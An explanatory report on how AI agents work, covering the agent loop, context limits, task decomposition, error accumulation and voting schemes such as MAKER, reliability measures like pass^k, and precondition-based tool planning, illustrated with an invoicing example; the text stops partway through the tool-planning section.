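# Task Decomposition, Tool Planning and Multi-Agent Coordination in AI Systems

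## Agents, tools and workflows

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task step by step. The model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Most actions are calls to tools, which are other programs such as search engines, databases and email services. People use agents to write software, look things up, answer customers and carry out office procedures, and they often have several agents work together on larger jobs.

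The idea of a software agent is much older than language models. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, date the growth of research interest to the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s, researchers had designed KQML, a language that let programs query one another and share information. Language models made agents more general, so an agent built on one often needs little or no task-specific training. It can work from a goal stated in ordinary words and use an unfamiliar tool when given a description of it.

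An AI agent can carry out a task of many steps by opening files, running commands and changing documents, whereas a chatbot answers questions with text. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the shift from chatbots to agents in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, using usage records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

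### The agent loop

Codex is also a useful example of how an agent works internally, because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in detail. The loop starts with a prompt, the full text sent to the model. In Codex, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request, and control returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

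The model only produces text. To call a tool, it writes a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, and the harness runs the tool and returns the result. In one of Bolin's examples, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model first calls "shell", a tool that runs commands on the computer. The inputs are a command that prints the file and the folder in which to run that command. The result is the text of the file. Both the call and the result stay in the prompt, so the model can use the file's contents on its next pass.

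For an unfamiliar tool, the model has only the tool's entry in the prompt, which gives a name, a short description and a list of inputs with the required ones marked. These entries can be poorly written. One sample entry in Bolin's post is named as a weather forecast tool but described as providing weather alerts for a US state, and its required inputs are latitude and longitude. A programmer would notice the inconsistency and look up the service, but an agent may call the tool without checking.

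Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, which at the start contains only the task. The function π represents the model choosing an action aₜ based on that history. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ means that the harness appends the new action and observation to the history. Apart from what the model learned in training, the next action depends only on the history, so a fact that never entered the history, or has since dropped out of it, has no influence on what the agent does.

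### Context windows and token budgets

Agents lose facts from the history because its size is limited. Models process text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are typically words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one pass, counting both the prompt and the output. When a long job fills the window, the system in Kim and colleagues' scheme truncates the history. Codex compacts the history instead, replacing the conversation so far with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. Compaction preserves the course of the work better than truncation does, but it still omits details, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones the agent will need later.

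Long histories also require a lot of computation, since the harness sends the whole prompt again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about five million tokens in total because it rereads the earlier ones each time. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that Codex avoids most of this computation through caching, which reuses earlier results whenever a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one. With caching, the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. However, changing the list of tools in the middle of a job alters the early part of the prompt, and the model then has to process everything after the change again.

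A token budget is the amount of text that a system may read and write on a task, and it serves as a measure of computation. It matters most in comparisons between one agent and several, since a team may beat a single agent only because it used more computation. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues matched the total number of passes through the loop, so each team member got fewer passes than the agent working alone. This left each member less room to read, call tools and correct itself.

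### Workflows as graphs

A workflow is the arrangement of subtasks, of the tools, agents and people that carry them out, and of the results that pass between them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses the term more narrowly, for systems in which programmers have fixed the sequence of steps in code, and calls a system an agent when the model directs its own steps. The broader definition covers both, because a model can draw up a workflow as the job proceeds.

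A workflow can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each subtask and an arrow from one subtask to another wherever the second needs the first one's result. Some workflows are chains. In an example from Anthropic, one model call writes an outline of a document, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the text. Other workflows branch into subtasks that do not need each other's results, as when one call answers a user's query while another screens it for inappropriate content. Two subtasks can run at the same time if no path of arrows leads from either to the other. The job takes at least as long as the slowest path through the graph, and extra agents cannot reduce that minimum unless they speed up the subtasks along that path.

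Consider a company that asks an agent system to invoice its 400 customers for the past month. The system has four tools:

| Tool | Inputs | Returned result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales database | A customer and a period | The customer's orders, prices and billing details |
| Currency converter | An amount, its currency and the currency wanted | The converted amount |
| Document generator | Billing details, order lines and a total | An invoice as a file |
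| Email tool | An address, a message and a file | A status message |

The graph for one customer has four points. The database lookup comes first, the converter needs the amount from it, the document generator needs the converted total, and the email tool needs the finished invoice. The document generator also needs the order lines from the database, and the email tool needs the address, so two more arrows run from the database to these tools. A wrong entry in the database can therefore reach the customer by more than one route. The complete job consists of 400 copies of this graph with no arrows between them. The order of work is fixed within each copy, but the company could have the copies done one after another, all at once, or in batches by different agents.

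The job is large enough for that choice to matter. With one call to each tool per customer, it takes 1,600 calls. If each call and its result together add 500 tokens, an agent that did everything in a single loop would end with a history of 800,000 tokens, nearly all about customers it had finished with.

### Capability and reliability

An agent that has produced one correct invoice has shown that it is capable of the task, but it may still be unreliable. If a system succeeds in 90% of independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is above 99.9999%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight is only about 43% (0.9⁸).

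For a system with success rate p, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k independent runs, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, or pᵏ. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. Over three attempts, its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 is 34.3%. Pass@k suits work in which a person picks the best of several drafts, while pass^k suits work whose output takes effect without review, which includes most invoicing. A 90% success rate per invoice would leave about 40 of the 400 customers with a wrong one, even if the system could have got those invoices right on another try.

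*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pass^k measure. It tests an agent that serves a simulated customer under a company's rules, and scores each run by comparing the company's database at the end with the state it should have been in. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but the measure is still in use.

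The 43% figure assumes that runs are independent and all have the same chance of success, which is often untrue. Two agents can both average 90% if one succeeds nine times in ten on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) averages 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a consistency score, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The second is much easier to work with because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person. The first could fail on any task, so someone has to check all of its work.

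*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each task. On one class of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3 scores, meaning it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On another class, 11 of the 13 agents never solved the same task three times in a row, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so trying again would have helped them little.

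Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether reliability improves as models do. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in a cleaned-up portion of τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. Accuracy rose considerably over the period. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to disturbances and the agents' ability to judge their own chances of success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with injected faults such as failed tool calls, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of going about a task. The evidence is limited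 to two tests with one harness each, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap may have changed. The distinction between accuracy and reliability does not depend on these results. The researchers note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may make a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Agents' success in actual use varies with the length and kind of task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates for the agents that the company's own researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.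 The kind of work mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

These figures describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed over the year. The Rundown AI reasonably infers in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that stronger models and better judgement about what to delegate could each explain part of the rise. The estimates also don't measure how often an agent would repeat a success on the same task. Still, the gap between 79% and 25% is wide enough to matter when designing a workflow. If a job includes one subtask of each kind, the average of the two rates is a poor guide to whether the job will succeed,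 because failure on the weaker subtask can be enough to make the whole job fail.

Three practices shape how a large job reaches agents and tools. Task decomposition divides the job into subtasks whose results can be combined into an overall result. Tool planning determines which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Coordination guides the actions of several agents so that they fit together. This takes more than exchanging messages and depends partly on the topology, the pattern of which agents communicate with each other.

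## Task decomposition and the accumulation of errors

When a system decomposes a task, it usually gives each subtask to a separate model call, agent, tool or person. Each recipient receives the material for its subtask and any earlier results it needs, but not the rest of the task.

Decomposition differs from step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Those steps all stay in one context, so the model can look back at any of them, but the context keeps growing and any mistakes remain in it. Decomposition also differs from running the same task many times and picking the most common answer. Repetition can correct a chance mistake, but every run still has to get through the whole task. A system can combine decomposition with repetition by splitting a task and running each subtask several times.

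Two prompting methods from 2022 made task decomposition popular for language models. In least-to-most prompting, by Denny Zhou and colleagues, a model lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer available for the next. Decomposed prompting, by Tushar Khot and colleagues, sends each subproblem to its own prompt or to another program. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) points out that methods like least-to-most prompting typically keep all the reasoning in a single response, while later multi-agent systems distribute the subtasks among separate agents.

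### Conditions for a good split

A split works if three conditions hold:

1. Whoever receives a subtask can solve it.
2. The results that pass from one subtask to another contain everything the receiver needs.
3. Correct results for the parts combine into a correct result for the whole.

The company with 400 invoices to send meets them easily. An agent with the four tools can produce one invoice, and it needs only that customer's orders, prices and billing details. If every invoice is right, so is the month's invoicing. The only exception is a requirement that spans customers. If invoice numbers must run without gaps, for instance, separate agents cannot each pick the next number, so the company has to assign the numbers in advance.

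Now suppose the company wants a schedule for a three-day conference with a budget of $30,000, and gives each day to a different agent. Each agent can plan a good day, but if each one spends $12,000, the conference will be $6,000 over budget. A cap of $10,000 a day would fix the total, but it would also rule out spending $18,000 on the first day, for a famous speaker, and $6,000 on each of the others. The agents could instead plan the days in order and pass on the remaining money, but then they couldn't work at the same time, and the first agent would have to decide how much to spend before anyone knew what the later days would cost. One agent that sees all three days can weigh them against each other, so the company should at least give the budget decision to a single agent.

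Splitting a task needlessly does harm. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worse than one agent in a crafting game. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a planning agent that is instructed to start with one worker and allowed to add more only when the task has independent parts, on the grounds that splitting for its own sake usually hurts accuracy. The available tools also limit how a task can be split, since a subtask is useless if no tool or agent can carry it out.

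How a task is split can matter more than whether it is split. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which simple repeated sampling beat six automated multi-agent frameworks in almost every case. On one context-heavy task where the automated frameworks failed, an expert-designed split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Anchan and Sen also describe work by Xu and colleagues, who cut long inputs into chunks and traced the errors to dependence between chunks, confusion that grows with chunk length, and faulty combination of the results. These sources of error correspond closely to failures of the three conditions. Chunking helped when confusion grew quickly with length and the chunks did not depend too much on each other.

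### What splitting gains

The clearest benefit of splitting up the job is a smaller context. An agent that invoices one customer needs at most 2,000 tokens of history, while a single agent doing the whole job needs up to 800,000. Without caching, the single agent would process about 640 million tokens and the 400 small agents about 2 million in total, excluding the standing instructions that each new agent has to read.

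Short contexts can also make the work more accurate. Anchan and Sen model an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, and becomes less reliable as its history fills up. In their illustration, it fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. Handing over to a fresh agent every five transactions resets the history, but the summary passed between agents may lose information. With these numbers, a single agent gets through 100 transactions without a mistake about once in 50,000 attempts, while the split system does so about 16% of the time. For a ledger of six transactions, the single agent does slightly better, because the one handoff adds more risk of error than the shorter history removes.

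The numbers in that illustration are invented, but Anchan and Sen then measured both effects on a ledger task with one model. From these measurements, they calculated that splitting the task would start to help at 10 transactions. As predicted, it helped at 20, 50 and 100, with success rates within 9 percentage points of those they had calculated. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the threshold of 10 is still a prediction.

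Isolating each step seems to have benefits beyond keeping the context short. Pushkin and Abbé had models solve two puzzles move by move, with the solution method in the prompt. In one arrangement, a model made as many moves as it could, then restarted from the current position with a clean context. In another, each call produced a single move. The single-move arrangement generally did better, except with GPT-5.2 on larger puzzles, apparently because that model handled a hard move better right after an easier one.

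Splitting also saves time, but only where subtasks do not wait for each other. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measure this for tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal. They separate a task's work, the number of operations it takes, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next commands. To estimate depth, they told agents their turn limit, enforced it, and looked for the lowest limit at which either of two models passed. Of 296 solved tasks that other researchers had generated automatically, 94% were solved within three turns, although the reported averages for two of the datasets were about 12 and 16 turns. The invoicing job also has much more work than depth, with 1,600 calls but never more than four that must run in sequence.

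The remaining gain is that a system can check results along the way. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in the third step. Checking the whole proof shows only that something is wrong, but checking single steps or small groups of steps can show where. If a group passes, every step in it is correct, but if it fails, the system can identify the wrong step only if it already knows that the others are right. The analysis also requires sound checks, which may give no answer but never approve a wrong step. A fixed set of tests for a program often doesn't meet this requirement, since faulty code can pass them all.

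### How errors accumulate

Every step in a job is a chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, and s steps succeed or fail independently, then

P(all s steps succeed) = pˢ

With p = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, the chance of a perfect run is about 37%. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Even odds at |
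|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps |

Errors can also accumulate in an undivided job, because it contains the same steps. Splitting the job can reduce this accumulation only if the system checks each result before passing it on.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a system can complete a task of ln q / ln p steps with a chosen success rate q. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length about ten times greater. For a 50% success rate, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length from 69 steps to 693, though the same improvement looks small on a test of short questions.

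How much damage an error does depends on where it falls in the workflow. If each of the 1,600 invoicing calls succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of a month with no errors is only 20%, but the expected number of wrong invoices is 1.6, and each affects only the customer who receives it. In a chain of 1,600 dependent steps, one early error could invalidate every step after it.

The formula also assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that errors cannot be corrected later. In practice, agents recover from many errors, but doing so takes extra steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may indicate repeated failures rather than a demanding task. Some steps also matter more than others. In the paper's running example, an agent took 98 actions in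 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy on each turn stays the same over a run. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as well.

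To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Planting wrong answers in the record lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Much larger models almost overcame the effect of length but not the effect of past errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

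Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For the other models, deleting old turns reduced the effect, which directly supports giving subtasks fresh contexts. The reasoning models could also do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models and the exercise is artificial, but it shows that models that all seem good at single steps can differ widely over many steps.

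### MAKER: one step per agent

Even a very low error rate ruins a long enough chain unless something corrects errors as they occur. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER to do this. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had done well up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, after which their success rate dropped to zero.

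MAKER gives every move to a new agent. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the position of the disks and a method for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt.

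For each move, the system collects several replies and treats identical ones as votes for the same answer. It accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. Before counting, it discards any reply that is longer than a set limit or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted replies because they had noticed that such replies often came from confused reasoning.

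The effect of the voting rule follows from a short argument. Suppose that votes are independent, and that each goes to the right answer with probability p or to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Since the original had k more right votes than wrong ones, the swapped version is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The same holds for every such sequence, so this factor is also the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones, and

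P(a step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

P(all s steps are right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With k = 1, the system takes the first answer it gets, and the second formula reduces to pˢ. At p = 0.999 and 1,048,575 steps, the system then has practically no chance of success. With k = 2 the chance is about 35%, and with k = 3 it is about 99.9%. Increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 999 times rarer, so k = 4 would give the same reliability on a task roughly a thousand times as long as k = 3 gives here.

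The cost grows slowly for the same reason. The right answer gains 2p − 1 votes on average with each reply, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) replies, and the whole task takes about

s × k / (2p − 1)

calls. To keep a fixed chance of overall success, k has to grow in proportion to ln s, which makes the total cost proportional to s ln s. At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the 20-disk puzzle needs about 3.15 million calls, three times as many as there are moves.

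Larger subtasks cost more, because a vote for m moves is useful only if nearly all of them are right. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.999, the cost rises by about 10% if each agent makes 100 moves, but by a factor of about 22,000 if each makes 10,000. By this formula alone, an error rate this low doesn't require limiting each agent to one move. But the formula leaves out the effect of a growing context on p, which is a separate reason to keep subtasks small.

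Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves and compared the expected costs. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of votes, after which the number of undecided moves fell exponentially.

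The run also showed why discarding replies was worthwhile. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they had more effect on how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. It happened on far more when the researchers repaired badly formatted replies and allowed long ones. Discarding such replies eliminated some of these cases.

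### Where voting fails

Every prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a plan, not find one. A short program could have produced the same moves. Meyerson and colleagues accept both points, but they wanted to study execution on its own, and the method is the one that models most often propose when nobody supplies one. In a smaller experiment, the agents also had to split up the problem themselves. They proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% for six-digit numbers. This answers part of the objection, though a multiplication is far easier to split than, say, an investigation into why a company's sales have fallen.

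Towers of Hanoi also has only one right move and one resulting position at each step, so correct answers all vote for the same option. In many other tasks, correct answers can differ. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that taking the most common of five answers gained only 2.0 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and 0.5 on a test of calling functions, because different pieces of code can all be correct and split the vote.

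One remedy is to group answers by meaning. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits business tasks into minimal actions, sends each action to several models, groups the outputs by similarity and accepts the largest group. If the vote is close, the system requests more outputs. By the paper's formula, five independent voters with an error rate of 5% each produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 voters on financial documents, customer support and contracts, at 80% lower cost.

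Patel and colleagues call this a 14,700-fold improvement, which is the ratio of 5% to 3.4 per million. An improvement that large requires errors to be independent or nearly so, as the voting formula assumes. They also assume that voters rarely agree on the same wrong answer. Their definition of a minimal action requires a single correct output that can be checked objectively. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps with differences in wording, but not with tasks that have several good answers.

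Voting also lowers accuracy when the right answer is not the most likely one. In MAKER's formula, if p is below one half, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With several competing wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common. *DIANOIA* gives an example from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, in which a model scored 70.0% when it answered once and 56.7% when its most common answer was used.

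Averages hide this problem, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be nearly always wrong on a few questions. Statistically, the votes are then correlated. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.1, 13 votes are worth about six, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. For repeated samples from one model, the correlation comes from differences in the difficulty of the questions. Adding votes then moves accuracy towards the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, and that share may be well below 100%.

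MAKER came close to such a failure. Most moves took three votes or slightly more, but one took 18 rounds. In the wrong replies, the model had misread the list of disks on a peg and taken the bottom disk for the top one. In the samples that Meyerson and colleagues print, two wrong replies give the same move but different resulting positions. The system compared moves and positions together, so these counted as different answers and split the vote for the wrong move. If the mistake had been slightly more consistent, it could have ended the run. The right answer eventually won, and its lead grew with extra samples, so it was probably the most likely answer all along.

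Pushkin and Abbé tested the same approach on a puzzle where such mistakes are common. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces on a line have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. For n = 12 this is 168 moves, while MAKER's run was more than 6,000 times as long. The prompt again included the method for solving the puzzle. With one move per call and no voting, the model o4-mini never solved the puzzle for n = 12. Voting until one answer led by three votes raised the success rate to 16%. For n = 13, the model never solved it, even with voting.

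The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a piece instead. Because these errors depended on particular positions, longer puzzles were not always harder. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run for n = 14, in none for n = 15 and in 96% for n = 16. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces, as in the Hanoi puzzle, might prevent many of these errors. If so, some apparent limits of voting come from the format in which one agent passes its result to the next.

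Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the agents slightly more context. The system first generates several single-move predictions and accepts the move if all agree. If they disagree, it generates eight-move sequences from the current position and the previous one, keeps only those consistent with the moves already made, and chooses the move by a vote among them. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% for n = 12 and 76% for n = 13. For n = 12, it used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.3 million for plain voting. Most of the improvement came from combining predictions that started at different positions, since a model that got a move wrong from one starting position often got it right from another.

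Other remedies also aim to make the votes less alike. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Pushkin and Abbé did not test a mixed group of models, but they found that the hard moves mostly differed from model to model, which supports the Six Sigma Agent's use of mixed models. Where a program can check a step, such as whether a puzzle move is legal, the system does not need to rely on agreement between votes.

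### Less tidy tasks

Outside puzzles, agents must work out the steps themselves, and the steps vary widely in difficulty. Recent tests still show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which covers work across several computer applications, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes long. In the longest group, 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

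Agents often do most of a long job and then fail to finish it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit on 77 terminal tasks, and for several mid-ranking systems the average credit was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than the share of tasks they completed. Agents also differ in how many steps they take, and part of what looks like endurance is wasting fewer of them. In the benchmark's records, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 37 steps on one group of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 67. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's.

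A model's measured success rate per step also depends on its harness. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps fell to about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the same model's score stayed fairly stable when it ran in the Codex harness.

Huang and colleagues went furthest in testing dependent steps. They built 105 terminal tasks, most with six segments that the agent receives one at a time in the same session. Each segment contains a step where the usual approach fails, and the next segment needs the correct result of that step. When the researchers removed that step from the reference solution, the next segment also failed in 84% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized model and the best of the six they tested, passed 47% of its runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 17%.

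Sonnet passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM 74%. Over six segments these rates compound to 47% and 16%, so a gap of 14 percentage points per segment became a threefold gap over the whole task. These results match the pˢ formula by construction, because Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean, which reproduces the overall rate when multiplied over the segments. The match therefore does not show that segments fail independently. All six models failed 29 of the 90 tasks that had results from every model, which suggests that failures cluster on particular tasks, much as they clustered on particular moves in Checkers Jumping.

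These tasks are difficult largely because of the software. On the few deep tasks in older collections that people had written or reviewed, agents spent their turns waiting for slow commands, reading long outputs and recovering from surprises such as an unfamiliar default setting, an outdated command format or a truncated file. An agent cannot plan around such details until it has seen them, and splitting the task into smaller parts would not have revealed them any sooner.

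## Tool planning

A tool plan specifies which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. Task decomposition can leave all of this undecided. It often divides a job by meaning, so it may produce a subtask that no tool can perform. For the company with 400 invoices to send, confirming that each customer has read the invoice is a sensible subtask, but none of the company's tools can do it. The email tool returns only a status message. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a split by meaning can also omit a stage that the job requires.

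Each of these choices can go wrong separately. Two tools that do much the same thing can differ greatly in the computing resources they use, and according to *PeakBench* (2026), an agent cannot work out this use from a tool's function alone. A single wrong word in an input can make a call fail. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call that requests "employees" when the field is named "employee_counts". Mistakes in the order of calls are easiest to see in a model of planning that is much older than language models.

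### Preconditions and effects

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) traces this classical model to STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. PDDL, a standard language from 1998, separated the description of available actions from that of each problem, so that one planning program could be used in many fields.

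In this model, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before it runs, and effects, which consist of the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If an action runs in state s, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan a₁, …, aₙ that starts in state s₀ is valid for a goal g if

pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i, and g ⊆ sₙ

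In words, every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end.

Suppose the company adds a fifth tool, which marks a customer's orders as billed, and the database lookup returns only open orders. At the start, the only relevant fact is that the orders are open. The goal is for the customer to have the invoice and the orders to be marked as billed.

| Call | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
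|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up orders | Orders open | Order data known | |
| 2. Convert amount | Order data known | Total known | |
| 3. Generate invoice | Order data known, total known | Invoice exists | |
| 4. Email invoice | Order data known, invoice exists | Customer has invoice | |
| 5. Mark orders as billed | Orders open | Orders billed | Orders open |

The plan is valid. The lookup can run because the orders are open, and it supplies the data for the converter. The converter supplies the total, so the document generator has both facts it needs. The email tool then has an address and a file. The orders are still open at that point, so the fifth call can close them.

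Swapping calls 2 and 3 breaks the plan, because the document generator would run before anything had produced the total. Moving call 5 to the front also breaks it, because marking the orders as billed makes the lookup's precondition false. Swapping calls 4 and 5 leaves the plan valid but makes it worse, because if the email then fails, the company's records show the orders as billed and the customer has no invoice. This difference doesn't appear in the model, where every action has its stated effects.

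With descriptions like these, a program can find the plan by itself. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) works backwards from the desired action through its preconditions to collect tools that might help, then searches forwards from the current state for a sequence that works. The backward pass ignores which facts each action makes false, so only the forward search would detect that billing the orders too early blocks the lookup.

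Reaching the goal doesn't prove that a plan was valid. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) describes a robot that has to put a candle in a basket. If the plan omits opening the basket, a program that steps through the plan may still record the goal as partly met, so the program also keeps a separate list of violated preconditions.

### When to plan

The classical model also assumes that the planner knows the state. An agent often doesn't, because it learns the facts from its tools as it goes along. It can plan all its calls before making any, choose each call after seeing the last result, or make a full plan and revise it only when something fails. Otani and colleagues write these options as follows, where q is the user's request, π is the model's choice and oₜ is the result of action aₜ:

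Planning first: (a₁, …, aₙ) = π(q)

Step by step: aₜ = π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

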